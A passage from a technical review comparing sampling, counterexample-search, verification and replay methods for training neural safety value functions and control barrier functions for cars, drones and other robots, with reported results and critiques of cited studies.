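In Park and Tu's tests on the F1Tenth car, switching from uniform sampling to RAD lowered IoU from 0.70 to 0.42 and the share of starting states from which the learned controller kept the car on the track from 67% to 40%. RAD also did slightly worse on the quadrotor and in the three-variable pursuit game. It did slightly better on the vertical drone, but by much less than the variation between runs. Park and Tu describe RAD as some improvement over uniform sampling and don't explain the drop on the car. One plausible cause is that some terms in the car's equations become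 very large at low speeds, where even a small error in the network's slope would produce a large residual. RAD would then concentrate points there whether or not the boundary was nearby.

The result agrees with a broader comparison in *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026), which tested RAD against plain random resampling on equations from physics, with ten runs per method and strong settings for the rest of the training. On the four equations in the main comparison, RAD's median error was roughly 2.5 to 5 times larger than that of random resampling, and on three of them RAD was the worst of five methods. Earlier comparisons favored RAD, but von Bargen and colleagues note that those studies mostly used the Adam optimizer, while theirs used a newer optimizer and kept RAD's original settings. Park and Tu used Adam, so a newer optimizer does not explain RAD's result on the car.

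### Following the network's own trajectories

Park and Tu's method, Steer2Reach, uses the network's slope instead of its residual to choose training points. Each training step begins with 512 new starting states, drawn uniformly. From each one, the program simulates a trajectory of 50 time steps. At every time step, it applies the control that maximizes ∇V · f according to the current network, together with the disturbance that minimizes it, and adds a little Gaussian noise to the state. This gives about 26,000 pairs of state and time. The program then picks a random batch of these pairs, 4,096 in the basic setting, and trains the network to reduce the residual there.

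The training points depend on the network's weights, because the weights determine the controls. If the optimizer accounted for this dependence, it could lower the loss by steering trajectories toward places where the residual is already small. Steer2Reach therefore treats the points as fixed when it computes the gradient. This loses little information, because the best control is usually at one of its limits and does not change when the weights change slightly. Park and Tu also tried smoothing the controls so that the gradient could pass through them, but training became unstable.

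The value stays constant along the best trajectory, so a cart that starts with a value of +0.5 keeps that value while it brakes. The trajectories therefore do not gather at the safety boundary. They place later training points where the best trajectories lead, and errors there are the ones that spread back to the starting states.

Park and Tu compared four ways of training on five systems, with three runs each:

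| System | Uniform, IoU | RAD, IoU | MPC-guided, IoU | Steer2Reach, IoU | MPC-guided, minutes | Steer2Reach, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0.827 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3-variable pursuit game | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 7-variable F1Tenth car | 0.701 | 0.417 | 0.960 | 0.736 | 306 | 106 |
| 13-variable quadrotor | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.988 | 0.954 | 118 | 87 |
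| 40-variable publisher-subscriber | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 83 | 51 |

Steer2Reach came close to MPC-guided DeepReach on every system except the car, without labels or a time curriculum. It was also faster on every system. Part of the speed advantage may come from the software, because Park and Tu wrote their own code for Steer2Reach but ran the published code for MPC-guided DeepReach.

On the three systems with known solutions, Steer2Reach also learned more accurate values. Its relative error on the 40-variable system was 0.098, compared with 0.568 for MPC-guided DeepReach. Uniform sampling (1.77) and RAD (2.25) both did worse than a network that returns zero everywhere, which would have an error of 1. MPC-guided DeepReach evidently got the sign of the value right almost everywhere but often got its size wrong. The two methods' IoU on this system differed by only half a percentage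 point, and Lee and colleagues found MPC-guided DeepReach slightly ahead in their own runs.

Both versions used the same network form and the same number of collocation points, so the comparison with uniform sampling is unusually well controlled. Park and Tu also tested whether the form of their networks explained the improvement. The networks have the form V = ℓ − (T − t) · ρ, where ρ cannot be negative, so the value never exceeds the present margin. On the 40-variable system, adding this restriction to uniform sampling reduced the error from 4.51 to about 2.8 at best. Steering the trajectories reduced it to 0.15 even without the restriction, so most of the benefit on this system came from where the points were placed.

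### Why the car's trajectories went astray

On the car, Steer2Reach scored 0.736, compared with 0.960 for MPC-guided DeepReach, but took about a third as long. Park and Tu attribute the lower score to the simulation errors described earlier, which put training points in the wrong places.

This can happen when a motion fades quickly. Suppose a sideways slip dies out with a time constant of 0.008 seconds. A simulation with steps of 0.02 seconds, the length used here, multiplies the slip by 1 − 0.02/0.008 = −1.5 at every step, so the simulated slip reverses direction and grows each time. After ten steps it is 58 times its original size, while the real slip has vanished.

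Park and Tu tried three fixes, none of which restored performance. Clipping lets a trajectory run to its end and then moves every point outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. If a trajectory leaves the range after 10 of its 50 steps and does not return, its last 40 points end up on the edge. Bounding moves the state back into the range as soon as it leaves and continues the simulation from there. This prevents runaway values, but the next unstable step can push the state out again, so the trajectory may stay near the edge for a long time.

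Discarding stray points avoids the crowding at the edges but leaves fewer points at later times. If half of the 512 trajectories leave the range after 10 steps, each early time has 512 points and each later time has only 256, even though residual training has to get the later times right first. The remaining trajectories may also be unrepresentative, since they come from states where the simulation is stable.

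The steering can also fail, because it relies on the slope of the learned value function, which Feng, Sahin and colleagues describe as hard to learn reliably over long periods, in high dimensions and where the function has kinks.

### Five hundred variables

Park and Tu also varied the size of the publisher-subscriber system from 2 to 500 variables. The error grew much more slowly with Steer2Reach than with uniform sampling. They conclude that steering finds the relevant parts of the state space even as the dimension rises.

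However, the system suits the method well because its subscribers do not affect one another. Adding more subscribers gives the network more inputs but introduces no new kind of behaviour.

The dynamics also move the samples toward the target. In Lee and colleagues' version, every variable lies between −1 and 1, and a state is in the target if the publisher's square plus the average square of the 39 subscribers is below 0.0625. Fewer than one uniformly drawn state in a trillion meets this condition. But the publisher's value shrinks by 39% in one second regardless of the controls, and damping also pulls the subscribers toward zero, so even trajectories under poorly chosen controls move much closer to the target.

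The test is therefore good evidence that Steer2Reach can handle hundreds of inputs when the solution is simple and trajectories converge on the important region. It gives little evidence about machines whose trajectories spread apart or whose boundary has many separate parts. The method had far more difficulty with the seven-variable car than with the 40-variable system.

### Bisecting the estimated boundary

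Lee and colleagues' Contract2Reach looks for training points on the safety boundary. It splits states from recent trajectories by whether the current network gives them a positive or negative value. It then draws a straight line between a state from each group and repeatedly halves the line to find where the value changes sign. This requires only evaluating the network, whereas boundary trajectories require the derivatives of the dynamics.

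Suppose the cart's half-trained network underestimates the braking distance and returns p − 0.4v² instead of p − 0.5v². Two visited states are one metre from the wall at 1 m/s, with a network value of +0.6, and 0.6 metres away at 2 m/s, with a value of −1. The midpoint has the value −0.1, so the sign change lies between it and the first state:

| Distance (m) | Speed toward the wall (m/s) | Network's value | Next half |
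|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.100 | toward the slower cart |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | +0.275 | toward the faster cart |
| 0.85 | 1.375 | +0.094 | toward the faster cart |
| 0.825 | 1.4375 | −0.002 | stop |

After four evaluations, the search has found a state almost exactly on the network's boundary but off the true one. The cart needs 1.03 metres to stop and has only 0.825, so the true value is −0.21. The state is a useful training point because a correct target there pushes the network's boundary outward. As training continues, new bisections find states near the boundary's new position.

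The target comes from the backward training in time slices described earlier. The slices are 0.02 seconds apart, each has its own network, and the value in the current slice satisfies

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) }

The first network-dependent value on the right-hand side comes from the finished slice. The second comes from the current slice after a small movement lasting Δs = 0.005 seconds. The two step lengths set β to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8.

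An exact update with this formula reduces any error in the current slice to at most 0.8 times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. This property comes from dividing time into steps, so the method needs no discount factor. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution approaches the true value function as both steps shrink, but the proof does not cover errors from the neural network or from the choice of samples. At β = 0.8, the standard worst-case bound on the controller's shortfall is 40 times the largest error in one update.

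Contract2Reach calculates two estimates for each training state. The first applies the formula over four small steps, but 41% of the estimate still comes from a slowly updated copy of the network in training. The second simulates the network's controls for up to 0.4 seconds on the quadrotor, then combines the smallest margin along the way with the finished slice's value at the end of the simulation. Like an MPC label, this second estimate cannot exceed the true value if the finished slice is accurate.

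The method uses the lower of the two estimates, so a state counts as safe only when both are positive. For the cart found by bisection, accurate later slices would give about −0.13 for the first estimate and −0.21 for the second, so the target would be −0.21, which is correct. If the network's controls were poor, the second estimate would be too low, and the filter would become too cautious instead of unsafe.

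On the vertical drone, Contract2Reach reached an IoU of 0.996, compared with 0.974 for MPC-guided DeepReach and 0.953 for Steer2Reach. Of the states it classified as safe, 0.06% were actually unsafe, compared with 1.41% and 2.58% for the other two methods. But according to the listed settings, Lee and colleagues used neither boundary sampling nor the lower-of-two rule on this system, so the result supports the time-sliced training but is not evidence for or against bisection.

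In Contract2Reach's quadrotor run, 42% of the starting states were on the estimated boundary, 28% came from recent trajectories and 30% were sampled uniformly. The run reached an IoU of 0.993 with 0.24% false-safe states. MPC-guided DeepReach was slightly better, at 0.998 and 0.14%, while Steer2Reach scored 0.950 and 0.20%. On the 40-variable system, Contract2Reach had 3.04% false-safe states, compared with 0.25% for MPC-guided DeepReach and 2.53% for Steer2Reach, although it placed the boundary more accurately than either on two-dimensional slices.

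These figures use the learning rate that gave each method its highest IoU. On the quadrotor, Contract2Reach's results changed very little across learning rates. Lee and colleagues do not report results for the same system without boundary sampling, so the sampling's contribution is unclear. Contract2Reach also differs from the other methods in its loss, which gives extra weight to the largest errors in each batch.

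### Weighting the transition region

Random noise in a system blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) computes the probability P that the system ends in an unwanted region at a fixed time. The controller is chosen to keep P low, and the disturbance is chosen to raise it. The informative states lie in the transition region, where P is not close to 0 or 1.

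Their sampler draws eight times as many uniform candidates as it needs, evaluates the current network at each one, and selects points in proportion to a weight. With the settings for their ten-variable quadrotor, the weight is

w(P) = 0.7 · 4P(1 − P) + 0.3P + 0.025(1 − P)

The first term is largest at P = 0.5 and zero at P = 0 and P = 1. The other terms keep some samples where P is close to 0 or 1. A candidate with P = 0.5 has a weight of about 0.86, compared with 0.3 at P = 1 and 0.025 at P = 0. It is therefore about 35 times as likely to be chosen as a candidate that the network predicts is completely safe (P = 0).

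An untrained network cannot locate the transition region, so for the first 50 of the 500 training rounds on this quadrotor, the sampler uses the known condition at the final time instead of the network's prediction. This places the early points around the edge of the unwanted region.

With the same network and nominal training budget, the weighted sampler had a relative error of 1.15%, compared with 99.6% for uniform sampling, but each figure comes from a single training run. Gim and colleagues measured the error on a two-dimensional slice of the ten-variable space, against a reference that restricts how the controller and disturbance may coordinate their actions across the three directions of motion.

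A network that returned zero everywhere would also have an error near 100%, so the uniform run seems to have failed outright rather than just blurring the boundary. Its error was already 93% a quarter of a second before the end. Scarcity alone does not obviously explain this. The unwanted region fills about 4% of the space, so a uniform batch of 50,000 points contains roughly 2,000 states inside it. Several runs with networks of different sizes would show whether uniform sampling consistently fails on this problem.

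### When the network has missed a piece of boundary

In the bisection example, sampling corrected a misplaced boundary, but a boundary missing from the network's estimate is harder to correct. Suppose a second obstacle stands on the cart's track and the network gives positive values to all the visited states around it. A line between two of those states may pass through the obstacle, but bisection skips it because both ends have the same sign. The sampler sends no extra points there, so training has little chance to correct the mistake, and the network continues to direct samples elsewhere.

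Each sampling rule has its own version of this self-confirming error. RAD does not detect a false solution that satisfies the equation. The transition weights give few points to a region where the network is confidently wrong. In Steer2Reach, the error can affect the choice of controls. For example, if a car is heading for a post and the network wrongly rates the right side as blocked, every trajectory that begins in front of the post swerves left. Points to the right of the post then come only from cars that started there or were already heading there.

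Noise is one possible safeguard, but Steer2Reach adds little of it. At the standard setting of 0.01, the noise accumulates over one second to a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each variable, if the dynamics neither amplify nor damp it. For the cart's position, that is about a centimetre. Noise this small can help the network learn the slope around a trajectory, but it will not move a car to the other side of a post. Park and Tu found that tuning the noise could reduce the error and that the best amount depended heavily on the problem. They did not test whether noise recovers missing parts of a boundary.

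Fresh starting states do more to prevent the loop, because Steer2Reach draws 512 of them uniformly at every training step, regardless of the network's predictions. But all its trajectories begin at time zero, so coverage is uniform only then. At later times, coverage depends on where the dynamics and the network's controls have taken the system. Contract2Reach avoids this weakness by drawing new uniform states for every time slice.

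Uniformly sampled points can also land in a missing region by chance, and the adaptive rule then adds more points around it. Smaller regions take longer to find. In the earlier example of five carts that fail only if all five crash, about 0.013% of states are doomed. With Contract2Reach's quadrotor settings, each round of data collection would include about 20,000 uniform starting states. Two or three of these would be doomed, or about 300 over the roughly 120 rounds for one slice. That is probably enough to discover the region, but a region a thousand times smaller would usually be missed.

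Contract2Reach also benefits from starting at the final time, where the boundary is known exactly. The boundary can move only a short distance between slices, at most four centimetres for a cart at 2 m/s. New doomed regions also cannot appear away from the failure set, because every doomed state leads to failure through other doomed states. A sampler that has the boundary right in one slice therefore has a good starting point for the next. It can still lose a thin region, and the error would then carry over to later slices.

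Similar safeguards appear outside safety research. *Solving stationary Fokker-Planck equations via adaptive sampling from solution-induced and residual-guided distributions* (2026) concerns equations for the long-run probabilities of random systems. It warns that the size of a residual does not directly measure the error in the solution. Its sampler combines points drawn from the network's predicted distribution with points where the residual is large, keeps some earlier training points, and continues to draw from the initial distribution.

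The evidence for drawing a share of training points uniformly is mostly indirect. The successful versions of Steer2Reach, Contract2Reach and the transition weights all included some broad coverage, and none of the three papers reports a run without it. RAD's score on the car collapsed even though half of its sampling probability was uniform, so a uniform share is not enough by itself. A direct test would start from a network with one obstacle erased and measure how long each sampler takes to find that obstacle again. Park and Tu, Lee and colleagues, and Gim and colleagues do not report such a test.

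## Searching for counterexamples when training barrier functions

A single state where the barrier condition fails, called a counterexample, shows that a candidate barrier function is invalid. It is also a useful training point. The adaptive samplers above rely on random draws or simulated trajectories to reach states where the network is wrong. Counterexample methods search for those states directly, using an optimizer or a verification program, and then retrain the function on what they find.

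The function from the bisection example, h = p − 0.4v², is not a valid barrier for the cart. On its boundary, h falls at a rate of 0.2|v| even under full braking, so the cart leaves the supposed safe set. The violation is 0.2 at 1 m/s and 0.4 at 2 m/s. With h = p − 0.6v², full braking raises h at a rate of 0.2|v|, so this candidate is valid, although it excludes some recoverable states.

### Climbing along the boundary

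Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, built a training method around this kind of search. They call a state saturated if keeping h from falling there takes more control than the machine has. The shortfall at a state x is

s(x) = −max over allowed u of ∇h · f(x, u)

A positive shortfall means that h falls whatever the filter does. Training solves a min-max problem:

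minimize over the network's weights ( max over boundary states x of s(x) )

Once the inner maximum is zero or less, the function is valid, because at every boundary state some allowed control can keep the system inside the safe set. Liu and colleagues impose the condition only on the boundary, so their filter doesn't change the controller's output until the system reaches it.

The algorithm alternates between a critic and a learner. The critic is a search procedure, unlike the safety critics of reinforcement learning, which are networks. It picks a random state inside the current safe set and another state nearby, and keeps the point where the line between them crosses the set's boundary. From there it takes 20 gradient steps that increase the shortfall, removing the part of each step that points off the boundary and correcting any remaining drift. For the candidate p − 0.4v², a search that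 starts at 1 m/s would move along the boundary toward higher speeds. The learner then changes the weights to reduce the shortfall at the worst states found.

Computing the shortfall requires finding the best control at each state. The control enters these dynamics linearly, and the control limits form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the program only has to compare the values at the corners instead of running a second search inside the first. The cart's control limits have two corners, full braking and full acceleration. Those of a drone with four rotors, each running between zero and full power, have 16.

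The form of the function can also keep failure states out of the safe set. Liu and colleagues start from a barrier that ignores the control limits and subtract (N(x) − N(x₀))², where N is the network and x₀ is a state that the user knows to be safe. The subtracted term is never negative and is zero at x₀, so training can shrink the set of states counted as safe but cannot add failure states to it or remove x₀. For an approaching cart, N = v/√2 with x₀ at rest would turn the plain margin p into p − v²/2, the exact answer. Because training could also remove violations simply by shrinking the set, the loss includes a term that rewards a larger set.

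The learner trains on a batch of counterexamples, with more weight on the worst ones. With a single counterexample, training can deadlock, because correcting the violation at one state creates a violation at another, and the next update reverses the change. A single counterexample also gives a poor gradient, because the correct gradient is the one at the true worst state, which a search of 20 steps may not reach. Larger batches tend to include better counterexamples, and averaging over them cancels some of the error.

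In the paper's appendix, training with one counterexample at a time never finished. Batches of 10 took 2.5 hours, batches of 50 or 100 took 1.9 hours, and batches of 500 took 11 hours, mainly because drawing so many boundary states is slow. The training time is about two hours in the main text, but averages 14 hours over five random seeds in the appendix.

### Balancing a pendulum on a drone

The main test is a quadcopter that carries an upright pendulum on top. The model has ten state variables: three angles for the quadcopter, two for the pendulum, and their rates of change. The filter has to keep the quadcopter from rolling or pitching too far and the pendulum from tipping over.

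| | Learned function | Hand-designed function | Safe MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary states without saturation | 99.00% | 78.68% | not measured |
| Simulated runs that stayed inside | 99.0–99.6% | 78.7–80.3% | 99.1–99.5% |
| Volume of safe set, relative to learned | 1 | 53.87 | 0.08 |

The ranges cover three controllers, with 5,000 runs each. For the hand-designed function, Liu and colleagues chose a simple formula and tuned its parameters with the same training objective.

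The learned function is much more reliable, but its safe set has less than a fiftieth of the volume of the hand-designed one. In ten dimensions, that is a factor of only about 1.5 in each dimension. Much of the hand-designed set's extra volume may consist of states where the hand-designed filter cannot keep the system safe. But the comparison doesn't show how reliable a hand-designed set of the same size as the learned one would be.

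We don't know how much of the true safe set the learned function recovers, because nobody can compute that set for this system. On a toy cart-pole problem with two variables, the learned set covered 95% of the largest possible safe set. On the larger system, raising the weight on the reward for volume from 0 to 200 made the learned set 3.3 times bigger.

Each run ended just after the system first reached the boundary, so the 99.6% applies to a single encounter. If each encounter carried the same independent risk, the system would stay safe through 100 of them only about two-thirds of the time. The remaining violations can also be severe. A longer search after training, with 10,000 states and 50 steps, found a shortfall of 15.19, compared with an average severity of 1.75.

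The search also relies on the model being accurate. When the drone's true moments of inertia were twice the modelled values, the share of runs that stayed inside fell to 89%.

### Proving that no counterexample is left

A gradient search that finds nothing does not prove that nothing is there. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a program that checks the entire region. Their system moves in discrete steps, and a bounded disturbance pushes it at each one. The condition at every state in the safe set is that some allowed control achieves

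h(f(x, u)) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x)) + L · w_max

where f(x, u) is the next state without a disturbance, w_max is the size of the largest disturbance, and L limits how fast h can change between neighbouring states. The last term leaves enough room for the worst disturbance.

The program starts with one box that contains every state satisfying the constraint. It finds the best control for the state in the middle. If that control fails, the middle state is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program calculates a lower bound on how well the same control works across the whole box. It approves the box if the bound is high enough or the box lies entirely outside the candidate's safe set. If neither is true, it splits the box in two. If a box becomes very small without a decision, the program returns its middle state as a possible counterexample. It can therefore reject a valid function, but it never accepts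 an invalid one. Each counterexample joins the training data, and training resumes from the previous weights.

The splitting is necessary because bounds are loose on large boxes. For example, under full braking, the valid candidate h = p − 0.6v² changes at a rate of −|v| + 1.2|v|. For speeds between 1 and 1.5 m/s, the true minimum of this rate is 0.2, but a program that bounds the two terms separately gets −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 and cannot verify the range. After it cuts the range into four equal pieces, every piece passes. If each of ten variables needed four pieces, the program would have to check about a million boxes.

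Shakhesi and colleagues obtained a verified quadratic barrier function in about eight minutes for a system with two variables and in about 12 minutes for a cart-pole with four. The cart-pole is an easier case than its size suggests because the learned function has just two variables. The constraint involves only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and speed don't affect either. Shakhesi and colleagues acknowledge that verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

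### Guarantees from samples alone

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proof does not always require the system's equations. It uses only recorded transitions and a known limit L on how quickly the system's response can vary. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a sampled state at each corner. The barrier function is linear on each triangle, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU network, a common type of neural network. An optimizer enforces the barrier condition at the corners with an extra margin of b · L · c, where b limits the function's slope and c is the triangle's longest side. This margin ensures that the condition also holds between the corners.

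Smaller triangles need less margin but more data, and the size of a uniform grid grows quickly with dimension. Strong and colleagues therefore also tried adding samples where the barrier function crosses zero or where the barrier condition is hardest to satisfy. On a linear system, this refinement used 453 samples, compared with 441 for a uniform grid. Both methods produced safe sets close to the largest possible one, so refinement did not save samples in this test.

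The extra margin also prevents the method from recovering the full safe set of a system like the cart. The method requires every boundary state to move strictly inward, but a cart on the braking curve can only move along the curve.

Strong and colleagues tested only systems with two state variables. Each optimization step took 1 to 110 seconds, and the number of steps ranged from 23 to 10,000.

### Training on whole regions

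*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller et al., 2026) builds the proof into the training loss. The method passes whole regions of states through the network, rather than individual states, and computes an enclosure, a set that contains every possible output. The loss penalizes the worst value in each enclosure. It has three parts, which require nonnegative values at the starting states, negative values at the unsafe states, and values that rise over time at the boundary. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the program finds it again at every training step by splitting the state space and discarding pieces that cannot contain a zero. Training stops when the total loss reaches zero, which proves that the function is valid.

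The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with up to nine variables. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs.

These systems have no control input, however, so the method proves that a system with fixed behaviour stays safe and does not choose among actions, as a safety filter must. The networks for all the systems with four or more variables also had only a single linear layer, so their boundaries are flat. A few exact points determine a flat boundary, which makes these problems far easier than the racing car or the pendulum.

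Curved boundaries take longer to learn. The slowest of the 13 systems has only two variables but needed a deeper network, which took 19 seconds to train. On the four-variable linear system, a single-layer network always succeeded in about a second. Deeper networks on the same system took between 47 seconds and more than seven minutes on average, depending on the settings, and succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs. Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the network and the splitting settings separately for each system, so the perfect success rate depends partly on that tuning.

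### Local search against complete verification

| Method | Largest system tested | Guarantee | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 variables | None; 99% of sampled boundary states pass | 2 hours, or 14 on average over five seeds |
| Shakhesi and colleagues | 4 variables, of which 2 matter | Whole safe set, with bounded disturbances | 12 minutes |
| Strong and colleagues | 2 variables | Whole safe set, if L is correct | 1–110 seconds per step, 23–10,000 steps |
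| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 variables, no control | Whole region | About 1 second |

Gradient search scales because the computation it needs depends on the number of starting states rather than the volume to be searched. It misses a violation if gradient ascent doesn't reach it from any starting state. In the pendulum experiment, half of each batch of 500 started from new random boundary states. If only a thousandth of the boundary leads to a particular violation, all 250 new starts miss it in about 78% of searches, but repeated searches would soon find it. If only a billionth of the boundary leads to it, finding it would take an average of four million searches.

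Complete verification would find both violations, but the evidence for it comes from systems with few variables or flat boundaries. A gradient search can first remove the easy violations with little compute, and a verifier can then look for the rest. Fewer rounds of verification are then needed, though the final proof still has to cover the whole region.

Partial certification is another option for complicated machines. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, certify as much of the boundary as they can and mark the rest as possible leaks. For neural controllers that steer a car along a path, they certified 99% of the boundary with a simple vehicle model, 86% with a model that includes sideways slip, and 91% in the racing simulator TORCS. A monitor can then warn a human driver before the car reaches an uncertified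 part. These percentages measure area rather than risk, so a car with an 86% certified boundary could still fail often if its controller tends to drive it toward the leaks.

### Replaying the worst stored states

When the data come from running a system, a program can store the visited states and train on them repeatedly. *Data-Efficient Control Barrier Function Refinement* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule from reinforcement learning to choose among the stored states. The method starts with a cautious hand-designed barrier and trains a network to correct it. In each round, the current filter controls the system for one episode, and the program adds the new states to its store. It then samples training batches from the store, choosing each state with probability proportional to its loss. New states get the highest priority until the program has calculated their loss.

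Dai and colleagues prove that this has the same effect on average as changing the loss function. Their loss grows in proportion to the size of the error e, so its gradient is equally strong for large and small errors. Drawing states in proportion to |e| multiplies each state's contribution by |e|, which gives the gradient of e²/2:

expected gradient, prioritized absolute loss = (1/ē) × expected gradient, uniform loss e²/2

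Here ē is the average absolute error over the stored states with nonzero loss. If two stored states have errors of 0.9 and 0.1, uniform sampling with the absolute loss gives them equal influence, while prioritized sampling gives the first nine times as much influence as the second. Uniform sampling with a squared loss would produce the same ratio. In DeepReach, residual-based sampling similarly turned an average of squared residuals into an average of cubed ones.

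Both sides of the equation are averages over stored states, so a state that the system never visited contributes nothing, however wrong the function is there. Prioritized replay therefore cannot supply new information, which has to come from the episodes. For the cart that always brakes at half strength, no choice of priorities will produce a state near the braking curve at high speed.

Dai and colleagues first tested prioritized replay on a unicycle robot with three state variables that had to get around a square obstacle. The hand-designed barrier treated the obstacle as a circle enclosing the square. Training ran for 200 rounds of 1,000 time steps, with ten batches of 128 states per round. In the second test, an arm with two one-metre links had to reach a target without touching a wall 1.75 metres away. The initial barrier kept the arm's tip within 1.5 metres, and training ran for 80 rounds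 of 3,000 steps, with 30 batches per round. In both tests, training with prioritized replay converged in fewer rounds than training without it and reached the same final performance. Dai and colleagues plot the learning curves but do not state a speed-up factor, and they compare only one training run with prioritized replay to one without.

Prioritized replay can also amplify the effect of wrong labels. Dai and colleagues label states by whether they satisfy the constraint at that moment. This is harmless for the unicycle, which can stop instantly, but a cart that can no longer stop before violating the constraint would also be labeled safe. No valid barrier can fit that label, so the state's loss would stay high and the program would keep sampling it.

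### Removing harmful data

Influence-based curation tries to find and delete such samples. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Li, Li and Chen, 2026) applies it to a network that predicts how dangerous a barrier setting would be near an obstacle. The filter uses these predictions to choose a setting, because a cautious one slows the robot and an aggressive one may cause a collision. At ten points during training, the program compares each training sample's gradient with the average gradient of 68 dangerous test cases. The sample's score combines these comparisons with the size of its own gradients. The program then removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

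On a simulated robot with four state variables, removing 10% of the data lowered the average prediction error from 4.39 to 2.83 and added about five minutes of computation. In a course with 16 obstacles, the robot collided three times when it used the network trained on all the data and never when it used the one trained on the reduced data. In 20 runs with a single obstacle, the two networks performed identically.

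There are good reasons to doubt that the deleted samples were harmful. A training step on one sample lowers the loss on any test case whose gradient points the same way, so a positive comparison score should mark a helpful sample. The calculation in the paper's proof supports this, but the stated result has the opposite sign, and the method treats samples with positive scores as harmful. Li and colleagues found positive scores for 80.8% of the training data, which is easier to explain if positive scores mark helpful samples.

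The lower error may have another explanation. Removing 10% of the original 1,050 training samples leaves 945, yet the curated network trained on 661, which is 70% of 945. The counts for the other removal rates fit the same pattern, so the curated data seems to have gone through a second 70/30 split into training and test sets. If so, the samples with the highest scores were also missing from the test set, and the error could have fallen without any improvement in the network. Testing every network, plus one trained after random deletions, on the same untouched data would show whether curation improved the network.

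The safety guarantee is also conditional. It requires the largest prediction error to stay below a limit, but the reported improvement is in an average. With the curated data, the guarantee holds only if a filter with perfect predictions would keep a safety margin of at least 47.7. Li and colleagues do not show that it would, and their probability estimates assume a margin of 10.

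## Gathering data by interaction, from demonstrations and in learned simulators

Most of the methods described so far use the equations of motion to compute a residual, optimize a label or trace a boundary trajectory. Engineers often have no usable equations for a humanoid robot whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground, or for a commercial racing simulator. Without them, they can only run the system, record what happens and train a safety critic on the recordings. The filter then depends heavily on which controller was running during the recording and on how the failures came about.

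### Learning from recorded transitions

For each recorded transition from x to x′, training moves the safety critic's estimate Q(x, u) toward the target

y = (1 − β) ℓ(x) + β min{ ℓ(x), Q(x′, μ(x′)) }

This is the discounted safety Bellman equation from earlier, with the actor μ, here called the backup policy, choosing the next action. Using the actor avoids searching over all actions, which would be slow for a robot with dozens of joints.

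Suppose the cart is one metre from the wall and coasts toward it at 2 m/s for a tenth of a second. It is then 0.8 metres away at the same speed, where the true value is −1.2. With β = 0.99, the target should be about −1.18. If the critic wrongly gives the next state a value of +0.3, the target is about +0.31. Nothing in this transition shows that the cart will crash, because it is still well clear of the wall. Information about the crash enters through the transition in which the cart hits the wall, and each update carries it back one step.

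A transition records how the system responded to one action, so it stays correct however much the policies change. Training can reuse it at any time by computing a new target with the current critic. The critic can therefore learn from data that a much worse controller collected.

Discounting makes later failures count less in the critic's estimates. Oh and colleagues used a discount factor of β = 0.992 for their racing filter, which makes 30 decisions per second. A failure ten seconds ahead then has about 9% of the weight it would have without discounting.

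### Fewer failures as the filter improves

An untrained filter lets the system fail often, which gives the critic many examples of failure. As the filter improves, failures and near-failures disappear from the new data, but the critic still has to be accurate in those states.

Suppose the first million transitions include 50,000 from near the safety boundary and later ones include almost none. A random batch of 256 initially contains about 13 of these near-failures. If the memory keeps every transition, a batch contains about one after ten million transitions. If it keeps only the latest million, the near-failures are gone by the end of the second million. Training then keeps fitting the network to ordinary states, and its values near the boundary can drift because no data there correct them. Prioritized replay can sample near-failures more often, but only while they remain in memory.

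The new data can also seem to confirm a boundary that is too cautious. Suppose the filter uses h = p − 0.8v² for the cart, so it keeps a cart moving at 2 m/s at least 3.2 metres from the wall. At the boundary, where h = 0, the barrier condition requires braking of at least 0.625 m/s². A cart that starts there and brakes at this rate stops right at the wall, so it appears to have needed the full 3.2 metres. Full braking would have stopped it 1.2 metres short of the wall. Crashes can show that a filter brakes too late, but showing that this filter is too cautious takes data from harder braking than it requires.

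### Old failures and backup rollouts

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, address both problems through the choice of training data. Their system has a task policy that proposes actions and a filter network that corrects them. A safety critic and a backup policy are needed only during training. The filter learns to minimize

‖u − u_proposed‖² + λ · max{ 0, δ − Q(x, u) }

where u is the corrected action, δ is a safety margin and λ is a large penalty. If some action is safe enough, the filter should choose one close to the proposal. If none is, the second term pushes it toward the action with the highest Q, which is the one that should do the least harm. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter already in place.

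The critic, the backup policy and the filter learn from a large replay buffer of past transitions, which keeps old failures and near-failures as the task policy changes. On some trajectories, the backup policy controls the system instead of the task policy. These trajectories go into the buffer but are not used to train the task policy.

Backup rollouts matter because the critic's target contains Q(x′, μ(x′)), the critic's own estimate for the backup action. If the system has never taken that action near x′, the estimate is an extrapolation. The backup policy also selects for high estimates, so it tends to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates. Running the policy provides data on what those actions do. For the cart, it would also supply the examples of full braking needed to correct an overcautious boundary.

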